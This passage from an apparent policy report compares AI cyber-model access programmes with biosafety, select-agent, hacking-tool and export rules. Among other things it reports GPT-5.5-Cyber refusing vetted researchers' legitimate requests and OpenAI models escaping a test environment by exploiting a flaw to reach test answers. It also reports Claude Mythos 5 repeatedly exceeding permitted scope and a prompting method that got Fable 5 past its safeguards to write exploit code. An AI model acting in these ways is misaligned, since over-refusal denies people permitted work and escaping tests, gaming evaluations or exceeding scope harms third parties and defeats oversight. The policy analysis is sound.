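Security researchers also complained to OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests even after they had passed the checks. The model completed only 57.3 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. This helps the researchers, but it also means OpenAI has to rely more on vetting, because the model will stop fewer of the bad requests from anyone who gets through.

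Delays mainly affect offensive teams. Anthropic's reviews for the Red Team tier are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, so a firm that applies now for a test next week will have to run it without the model. The two-day target for Defense Access is more reasonable, though an organisation that discovers a break-in on Friday night would need to have applied already.

### Who chooses the defenders

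A more basic objection is that private companies are deciding which defenders get the best tools. By June 2026 Glasswing had about 200 members. When Anthropic announced this figure, it also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. On those numbers, at most about one in a thousand had access. The first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had large security teams.

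Choosing large software suppliers was still defensible. A flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than a flaw in a small firm's booking system, and when a large supplier fixes its software, its customers benefit without having access to the model. Small organisations with unusual or home-made software benefit much less from these fixes, and they face the same attackers once other companies release similar models.

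Anthropic has responded mainly by widening access. It opened the October programme to individuals and to security teams of any size, and promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help infrastructure operators. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase can't guarantee a place in Daybreak. This addresses the suspicion that access is simply for sale, but OpenAI still decides who gets in.

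Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body, with members from the public and private sectors, might eventually be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could have less of a commercial interest in who gets access. For now, the US government is the only outsider with a formal role in Anthropic's decisions, and only in the top tier, which is unlikely to reassure a foreign power company that wants to test its own grid.

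Wider access to the models won't help much if nobody has time to act on the flaws people find with them. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them, and in October it conceded that it hadn't yet reduced the risk enough. Volunteers who maintain popular programs may need help with repairs more than they need more reports.

### After approval

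Access can spread from an approved organisation to people who haven't been vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid approved users from giving customers access to the less restricted models without a separate agreement. Anthropic will approve a service in which a security firm's staff run the model and give customers only the finished work, but it doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

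Vetted access may be weakest on Anthropic's plan for small teams, where Defense Access automatically covers every user in the organisation and an administrator can't limit it to the security staff. A marketing assistant at a vetted firm could then have the same reduced safeguards as the analyst whose work justified them. Larger customers can avoid this, and Anthropic advises them to give most employees no special access.

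## Pathogen rules: biosafety levels and select agents

American laboratories have vetted the people who handle certain dangerous microbes since 2003, and they had rules for preventing accidents before then. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and equipment that reduce the risk of "unintentional exposure" or release, and biosecurity as the control of dangerous materials and information to prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release.

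Biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, set out how carefully people must work with an organism. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, controls who may have listed organisms and toxins.

### Four levels of care

The levels come from a manual by two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Staff need specific training and use a ventilated cabinet for procedures likely to create splashes or airborne droplets.

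Level 3 is for microbes, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Fans draw air into the laboratory so that contaminated air doesn't leak out, and staff open cultures only inside cabinets. Level 4 is for exotic viruses that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or reach into a sealed cabinet through built-in gloves.

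All these precautions assume that the staff want to avoid an accident. A terrorist with good technique could work quite safely at level 4.

The right level also depends on the task, as it does on Crawford's scale. A hospital laboratory can test a sample for anthrax at level 2, but growing large quantities calls for level 3.

Biosafety levels are mostly guidance. According to the news service Legis1 (2026), the Congressional Research Service found in July that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity outside the select agent programme. But NIH attaches safety conditions to its grants. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending its rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards and cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

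### How a laboratory gets a select agent

A select agent is a microbe or toxin that officials have listed because it could severely threaten people, animals or crops. In deciding what to list, they consider how much harm an agent does, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. They review the list at least every two years. At the end of 2024 it had nearly 70 entries. Fourteen of them were in Tier 1, which is for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects.

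A university that wants to study plague bacteria, a Tier 1 agent, first applies to the select agent programme for registration. The application names the agents, the people who will have access to them, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers only the work and places described in it. In 2024 the programme approved 960 changes to existing registrations, more than half of them to a project's objectives or supporting documents. It also approved seven new applications, one of which dated from 2019. By comparison, Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days.

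Each person then needs a security risk assessment by the FBI. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains that, under the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, a laboratory may not give anyone access without government approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* defines access to include anyone who could get hold of an agent, such as a person who can open the freezer. If the same standard applied to AI models, everyone who could use a model through Anthropic's plan for small teams, including a marketing assistant, would need an individual assessment.

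The FBI searches electronic records for legal grounds to deny approval, including serious convictions, unlawful drug use and suspected links to terrorism. Approval lasts three years. The search doesn't test laboratory skill, but separate rules require each person to have suitable education, training or experience.

Because plague is in Tier 1, the university must also judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep watching for problems afterwards. Staff must report worrying changes in their own circumstances and their colleagues' behaviour. Tier 1 agents also require extra physical barriers and alarms.

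Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and they check safety as well as security. A laboratory can therefore lose its registration through carelessness, so the programme isn't aimed only at malice. The university needs approval before each transfer of plague bacteria, and the recipient must be registered too. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. Laboratories need separate permission for some experiments, such as giving an agent drug resistance that could make the disease harder to control.

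Finally, the university must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A loss means it can't account for an agent. A release means someone at work was exposed or the agent got past the main containment barriers, so a needle prick counts even if nothing leaves the room.

### Dangerous to handle, or useful to an attacker

Some organisms rank high in one system and low in the other. The table uses the select agent list in force at the end of 2024.

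| Organism | Usual biosafety level | Select agent status | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 3 for cultures | Not listed | Easy to inhale in a laboratory, but slow to cause illness and usually treatable |
| Bacteria that make botulinum toxin | 2 for routine work | Tier 1 | The toxin is extremely lethal, but the disease doesn't spread between people |
| Lassa virus | 4 | Listed, but not Tier 1 | Very dangerous to staff, but officials rank other agents higher for misuse |
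| Rinderpest virus | Special animal containment | Tier 1 | Harmless to people, but it killed vast numbers of cattle before its eradication |
| *Ralstonia solanacearum*, a plant bacterium | Special plant containment | Listed, but not Tier 1 | Harmless to people, but it destroys crops such as potatoes |

The mismatch is common. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 48 of the 65 registered organisations approved to work at level 2 were approved to work with Tier 1 agents at that level. Only eight organisations had level 4 laboratories. A single scale would either put botulism in the same class as salmonella or require FBI checks on staff at every tuberculosis laboratory.

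### Many accidents and no reported thefts

The programme's newest annual report covers 2024.

| Measure | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 | 119 registered for Tier 1 agents |
| People with approved access | 8,902 | At the end of the year |
| People refused | 18 | Four appealed, and none succeeded |
| Thefts | 0 | |
| Losses | 9 | Eight were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the other agent |
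| Releases | 273 | 83 from registered organisations and 190 from unregistered ones |

Accidents are far more common than thefts, but the harm per incident matters too. None of the releases made anyone ill, and a single theft that led to an epidemic could do more harm than decades of needle pricks.

Most of the releases happened outside the vetted group, in unregistered laboratories. These laboratories, many of which test patient samples, sometimes discover a select agent only after a technician has handled it on an open bench. They gave medical checks or treatment to 876 people, or between four and five per laboratory. Registered organisations gave them to 69 people, fewer than two per organisation. Much of the difference is probably because registered organisations know which agent they are handling. Background checks on the technicians would not have helped, and more training would have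 helped only if it had led them to treat unknown samples more cautiously.

The absence of thefts is weak evidence that vetting works. If one person in 100,000 is malicious, as in the invented example, a group of 8,902 people would contain 0.09 malicious people on average. Officials would see no thefts in most years even if they vetted nobody. Vetting may also deter people from applying, but the figures don't measure how many.

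The reasons for the 18 refusals also don't show whether the FBI kept out anybody dangerous. Seven people were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment, and one fell under a legal bar concerning mental illness. None was refused over suspected terrorism.

Thefts of microbes are also hard to detect. Someone could take a trace of a culture, grow more elsewhere and leave every vial in its place. Laboratories don't always know what they have, either. Since 2003, select agents have turned up at unregistered facilities at least 100 times, according to a government notice described in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. In 2014, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox that had sat for decades in a storage room on the NIH campus, where nobody would have noticed if they had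 been stolen.

A fair test would compare similar laboratories with and without vetting. American law rules that out by requiring the FBI check at every laboratory that holds select agents.

### The anthrax letters

Congress required these checks after an attack apparently carried out by someone who worked in American biodefence. In September and October 2001, the attacker posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

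Investigators first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The government later cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same institute who had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

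The FBI traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, using rare genetic variants found in both. It also cited his mental health and the unusual late-night hours he had spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the letters were posted. But more than 100 people had access to the flask or to samples from it. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Congress's auditors later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed.

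If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, the attacker would have passed any test of competence. Ivins helped analyse the spores from one of the letters. He would also have passed the later records check, since he kept his access to anthrax for several years after the FBI began vetting laboratory staff. After his death, a panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from secure work. The Tier 1 suitability rules, which came into force in 2013, address this weakness by having employers and colleagues look for warning signs that a criminal records search would miss.

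A theft report would not have exposed him either. He was responsible for the flask, and taking a little from it would have left no obvious gap in the inventory.

Even if the FBI was wrong, the sender needed a strain of anthrax that few laboratories had and enough skill to turn it into a fine powder. The letters are therefore evidence against treating technical training as proof of good character. But we can't tell from one case how often trained people turn malicious, and thousands of others have worked with these agents without carrying out any known attack.

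AI companies that accept security testers' certifications face the same problem, but, unlike Ivins's employer, they can record everything an approved user asks a model to do.

### Research the government won't fund

Neither biosafety levels nor the select agent list fully covers experiments that make a microbe more dangerous. The July 2026 research policy defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatments or vaccines, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. The definition covers only research that could also cause serious harm to society. The federal government won't fund research that seeks such an outcome, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of achieving it.

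Good intentions and excellent containment don't exempt a project, so this work falls at Crawford's level 1, at least for anyone who wants federal money. Research that only might produce one of the outcomes can still get funding if a new independent body first reviews it to make sure it stays out of the prohibited category. A scientist whose work unexpectedly enters that category must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. One who fails to recognise and report it, whether through carelessness or dishonesty, can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding.

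The policy isn't fully in operation yet. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review system are ready. The funding ban doesn't cover privately funded research, but institutions that also receive federal money must report it. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

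NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit ban of its kind. Scientists' reactions have been mixed. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will make it harder to know which studies it covers. Infectious disease experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

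### Buying DNA

Securing stored pathogens does little to stop an attacker who can build one. In 2017, news broke that Canadian researchers had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order pieces of DNA that cost about $100,000. Companies that make DNA therefore have to decide, as AI companies do, which requests from strangers to fulfil.

The US government first asked these companies to screen orders voluntarily in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 order overturned that approach and left the rules uncertain.

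The White House replaced them on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from a nonprofit security organisation, describes the new requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory DNA printers must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

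The rules take full effect in October 2027. Privately funded buyers are exempt, so an attacker could look for a supplier that serves only private customers and doesn't screen. NTI wants Congress to close this gap and points to bills in both chambers. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening.

DNA screening checks both the customer and the order, while the FBI check covers only the person. AI companies likewise verify users and filter their requests. For DNA, the government will also set the standards and test the screening systems, so customers won't have to rely on the suppliers' assurances.

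### What Anthropic borrowed

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels of September 2023 borrowed the biosafety levels' numbering and the principle that greater danger calls for stricter containment. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't yet much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later, and said it would pause training if models became more capable before the necessary safety measures were ready.

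The comparison with laboratories was only partly accurate. A microbe gets a high biosafety level because it might infect someone trying to handle it properly, whereas a model could reach Anthropic's level 3 simply because it would help an attacker. The 2023 policy also distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, such as theft, and possession is the main concern of the select agent rules.

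Anthropic's current weapons thresholds are even closer to those rules. Like Tier 1, they concern deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties, and the accompanying precautions include protection against theft and exemptions for trusted users. OpenAI likewise gives only vetted users access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model.

The biosafety levels fit unauthorised model actions better. A virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone intending it, much as OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment. Barriers, alarms and a plan for stopping the work help in both cases, whatever the staff's motives. But unlike a virus, the models looked for the answers to a test and exploited a software flaw to reach them, so a barrier designed for accidental leaks may be too weak for a model.

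### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials can regulate pathogens by list because each one is separate. A laboratory registered for plague doesn't automatically get foot-and-mouth disease. A general AI model has no such boundary between the knowledge a vaccine researcher needs and the knowledge a weapon maker needs. A company can filter requests about particular organisms, but the ability remains in the model, and a user may still reach it with a jailbreak.

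The July policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, because a list of existing microbes can't include one that nobody has made yet. This makes it more like an AI capability threshold, and it has drawn similar complaints about vagueness. The select agent list still applies, so officials can be precise about known agents while using judgement for new ones. AI companies have few clearly defined items to put on such a list.

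Models are also easier to copy and move than microbes, although the difference is easy to exaggerate. Microbes multiply, so a thief needs only a trace, just as a model thief needs only one copy. But growing and keeping a dangerous microbe takes equipment and skill, and somebody has to carry it from place to place. With 231 transfers in a year, officials can approve each one individually. A stolen model could be copied to thousands of computers in a day, and every copy would work as well as the original.

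The government can check about 9,000 people individually and inspect their laboratories. More than a billion people use AI, so an AI company can apply comparable scrutiny only to a small group with special access. The company also lacks the FBI's records and cannot prosecute someone who lies to it.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers does have better control in one respect. It can monitor each request as it arrives and, if it notices a problem, close the account within minutes. Select agent inspectors usually return for a full renewal inspection about every three years, and nobody can switch off a stolen culture remotely.

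## Controls on hacking tools

Software for breaking into computers is even easier to copy than a microbe, and many more people need it for honest work. Testers who break into a company's network with its permission use much the same programs as criminals. The main controls on these programs are laws against making or supplying them for crime, export rules that limit who can buy them abroad, and the customer checks that some vendors require before a sale.

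### Criminal law and the purpose of a program

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main international treaty on cybercrime. Its Article 6 covers anyone who makes, sells, obtains or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime and intends someone to use it that way.

The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, explains those words in its explanatory report. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a tool met that test. They also rejected covering every tool and letting guilt depend on intent alone. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also exempts tools for authorised testing. Countries may opt out of most of the article, but they must at least outlaw the sale of passwords and access codes.

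Germany adopted its version, section 202c of the criminal code, in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on data by making, obtaining or passing on a program whose purpose is to commit that crime. The maximum sentence was then a year in prison.

Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court because they feared it covered what they did every day. The first managed a firm that tested clients' systems, sometimes with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. The second, a professor in Berlin, gave his students tools such as nmap, which gathers information about computers on a network. He assumed that a few of them used the tools to break into computers illegally, and he had heard of cases. The third had nmap on his own Linux computer.

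In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints from a professor, a Linux user and a security-testing firm because the law on hacking tools didn't threaten any of them, but its reasons narrowed the offence considerably. A program counts as a criminal tool only if someone developed or modified it for crime and that intention shows outwardly, perhaps in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, isn't enough. That protected the professor and the Linux user. Some of the firm's programs probably did count as criminal tools, but the firm used them with its clients' consent, so it wasn't preparing a crime.

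The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a program's purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. It also argued that criminals would still get their tools from abroad, while defenders would find their work harder. The ruling dealt with much of the worry about defenders, at least for those who have permission.

Many volunteers who look for security flaws don't have permission to test the systems. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) explains that section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes the break-in itself, whatever the motive. A volunteer who gets past a system's protection without permission and reports the flaw is therefore admitting to an offence. Asking first often fails, because a product may contain parts from many manufacturers and all of them have to agree. In research the paper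 cites, more than half of the product managers contacted never replied, and only about 13 per cent of those asked allowed testing without restrictions.

Germany's justice ministry drafted a reform to separate acceptable security research from conduct that deserves punishment (BMJ, 2024). According to heise's *The new cybercriminal law*, the draft left section 202c unchanged because an exemption for researchers under 202a should also protect their preparations. In August 2026, researchers were still waiting for a reform.

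British law goes further in one respect. Under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, someone who supplies a tool can be guilty without wanting a crime, if he believes somebody is likely to use the tool for one. The Berlin professor might have had more to fear from this rule. The security company Rapid7 (2021) warned that the rule endangered open-source testing tools and proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is real.

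The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, softens the rule. Prosecutors have to prove belief, and suspicion isn't enough. They should consider whether the tool has many legitimate users, whether its supplier sells it through legitimate channels, and whether the supplier sent it to "a closed and vetted list" of security professionals or posted it openly. Vetting customers can therefore help a supplier in court as well as keep criminals out. The CyberUp campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) objected that only a change in the law could give researchers the comfort they need.

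### How the export rules came about

Under export control, the seller must work out before a sale whether it needs the government's permission. Officials publish a control list that describes products by their technical features, and selling a listed product abroad may require a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Its *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as permission to export a listed product under stated conditions without applying for a licence.

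Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country applies the controls through its own laws. In 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

Intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes or changes data or makes the computer run someone else's instructions. The members put on the list the systems that people use to create, deliver or control this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They didn't list the software itself, so a researcher could still send a colleague abroad a sample of a virus.

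The control on knowledge for developing intrusion software caused most of the trouble. An engineer who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to explain exactly how to exploit it, and that explanation can closely resemble the controlled knowledge. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, it received more than 300 comments. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, companies, universities and others argued that the rule was too broad and would undermine legitimate security work.

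The United States renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members. In 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or for responding to an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) set out the American rule, which took effect in March 2022 with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

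### One product under the American rule

Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing product that plants a small program on a client's computer, hides it from antivirus software and lets the tester control it remotely. The company first has to decide whether the product is on the export control list. It probably is, since it delivers and controls intrusion software. A simple network scanner such as nmap isn't, and software that anyone can freely download is generally outside the export rules anyway.

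The company then has to check the destination, the user and the purpose. The table applies the exception, as it stood in August 2026 in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, to some possible buyers.

| Buyer | Does the exception cover the sale? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A security firm in Germany | Yes | Nothing about the destination, user or purpose rules it out |
| The same firm, if the seller has reason to know it will break into a rival's network | No | Purpose |
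| A private company in Israel | Yes | For Israel, the limits apply to government users |
| Israel's defence ministry | No | User |
| Israel's national incident response team, during an attack | Yes | User and purpose |
| A security firm in China | No | Destination and user |
| A Chinese software maker that needs the tool to help fix a reported flaw | Yes | Purpose |
| A hospital in China | Yes | User |
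| Anyone in Iran | No | Destination |

If the answer is no, the company can still make the sale, but it must apply for a licence or find another exception that fits. Sanctions on a particular buyer could block the sale even if the answer is yes.

Government users also include any airport or telephone company in which the state controls a quarter of the votes. Banks, insurers, hospitals and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies get favourable treatment.

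The purpose test depends on whether the owner or operator of the target system has given permission. A German police force could normally buy the product under the exception. But if the seller knew that officers would use it to get into suspects' phones, the wording seems to rule out the exception, because the phones' owners wouldn't have agreed.

Penetration-testing products often encrypt their traffic, and encryption products have their own licence exception, which a seller might have used to avoid the purpose test. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) explains that officials closed this potential loophole in May 2022 by adding a matching restriction to the encryption exception.

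The company never has to find out whether the buyer can use the product safely. A Chinese hospital with no security staff can buy it without a licence, while an expert Chinese testing firm normally can't. That makes sense if the worry is that the firm might work for its government, but it would be a strange way to prevent accidents.

### Cobalt Strike and its stolen copies

The product in the example closely resembles Cobalt Strike, which red teams have used since 2012 to imitate real attackers. Fortra, the security company that has owned it since 2020, vets prospective buyers. Criminals got it anyway by stealing older versions and removing the licence checks.

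In 2021, attackers used one of these "cracked" copies against Ireland's health service. They avoided Fortra's vetting because they didn't have to buy the software from Fortra. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80 per cent of the service's IT system, and over 100,000 people were offline. According to Microsoft, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

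Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a joint campaign with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about threats. The partners used legal action and takedown notices to hosting companies to target the servers and web domains that stolen copies of Cobalt Strike relied on, because Fortra couldn't delete the copies from criminals' computers. Police joined through an international effort called Operation Morpheus. HEAL Security's *Cobalt Strike abuse in the wild drops 80%, says Fortra* reports that more than 200 malicious domains were disrupted.

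Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (March 2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. "Dwell time", roughly how long attackers last before a takedown, had fallen to less than a week in the United States. Fortra attributed much of this speed to systems that could now identify a copy, verify it and notify the hosting company automatically.

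An 80 per cent fall is impressive, and the campaign probably caused a good part of it. But the number comes from the vendor and counts the copies that people observed, so it would also fall if criminals hid them better. It doesn't measure attacks, either. Some criminals have moved to other tools, including free ones such as Sliver, and someone needs only one working copy to carry out an attack like the one in Ireland. The partners also have to continue the campaign, because a criminal who loses a server can install the same stolen copy on another.

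An AI company would have the same problem as Fortra if someone stole its model, though not while the model stays on the company's own servers.

### Permission instead of care

Criminal law and the export rule both treat hacking tools as safe unless used maliciously. Intent and the buyer's identity matter a great deal, but nobody has to pass a test of skill. Care comes instead from clients, who look for penetration testers with certifications and a good reputation, and from contracts, which list the systems testers may touch. This has worked reasonably well because a clumsy tester mostly harms the client, who agreed to the test and can choose someone better next time.

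British law punishes some carelessness. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the person knew they had no permission for what they were doing. Someone who crashes a hospital's appointment system during an authorised test hasn't committed that offence, although the hospital might sue.

### Tools that choose their own targets

Cobalt Strike needs an operator to direct it, but an AI model may find a flaw, write the attack and pick the next target within a single task. It is therefore less clear that rules about people's intentions will be enough for AI models.

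Under the German court's test, a general model such as Claude or GPT would be legal, like the network scanner nmap. A model that a company trained specifically for authorised attacks should also be legal, because of the exemption for testing. The judges refused to base guilt on how suitable a program is for crime, which is roughly what a capability threshold for hacking measures. Both approaches can be right, because a court decides whether a person deserves punishment, while an AI company has to choose precautions before anyone has done anything wrong.

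A criminal who asks a model to break into a bank is as guilty as one who uses Cobalt Strike. Guilt is harder to assign when nobody asked for the break-in, as with Hugging Face. Every offence in the Budapest Convention requires intent, so the treaty would not easily cover what OpenAI's staff did, however careless they were.

Earlier programs have also done more than their creators intended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself much faster than he expected, and thousands of machines slowed down or crashed. An American appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to get into computers without permission, even though he hadn't meant to damage them, whereas OpenAI's staff meant to do neither.

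The purpose test in the export rule is also awkward to apply. It depends on whether the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the product "will be used" against a system without its owner's permission. Claude Mythos 5 overstepped so often in the British tests described earlier that a company supplying it for similar work, with similar internet access, would have reason to expect it to do so again, even with an honest customer. But the rule was presumably written with the customer's plans in mind, and it isn't obvious that a model's own behaviour counts as "use".

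Selling only to vetted customers still helps against criminals, but AI models let more people do damage by mistake. Conventional hacking tools take some skill to use, which keeps out many criminals and most careless amateurs. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a model to check whether her site is secure. She can give permission to test the shop, but it runs on a hosting company's server along with hundreds of others. If the model goes on to attack the server, it exceeds any permission she could give. She may not know that the server belongs to someone else, which a professional tester would have checked first.

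So a model like this needs some of the care that the older rules leave to professionals and their contracts. The vetted tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI provide part of that care, since both companies check who their customers are and set conditions on how they work.

The owner's permission is probably the most useful part of the older rules to keep, because engineers can turn it into a technical limit. If a client has agreed to a test of 12 machines, the tester can block the model's connections to everything else. This works whether the danger comes from a dishonest or careless employee of the tester or from the model itself. Such limits can still fail, as the escape of OpenAI's models showed.

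Governments are starting to prepare for AI incidents that nobody intended. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that officials were working out how to respond when autonomous AI agents cause a serious incident. Such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials are also considering how to ensure near misses are identified and reported, and whether the law that protects essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, should cover loss of control over AI.

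## Export rules for AI models and the problem of public weights

In June 2026 the US government used export law to control who could use two AI models. Its rule for conventional hacking tools depends on the destination, the buyer and the purpose, but the June order depended only on whether the user was a foreign national.

### How export law can reach a model

American export rules cover both goods and technology, which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. In an AI model, the weights are most likely to qualify. These are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design has the whole working model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. If so, an engineer who sends them to a colleague in Paris is exporting them.

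An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a Californian company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The relevant country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign.

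The government can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve these letters, so the government can act within days. However, other companies may not know what the rule is or whether it will apply to them next.

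Export rules work best when one party hands a definite item to another. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that a hosted model is a service people can call from anywhere at any time. Its users send prompts and get answers but never receive the weights.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export bureau announced the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American attempt to control models. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it also covered the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, which their developers keep private. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act.

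The rule exempted open-weight models, however much computing power went into them, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one, but this second exemption meant that the rule would cover fewer closed models as open models improved. The first exemption meant that a developer who needed a licence to sell its weights to a Chinese company could publish them to the whole world, including the Chinese army, without one.

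Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to start, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The bureau objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of friendly countries to "second-tier status". The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, so when the government decided to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, the only entry for model weights on its control list was one it had promised not to enforce.

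### The June directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

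On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

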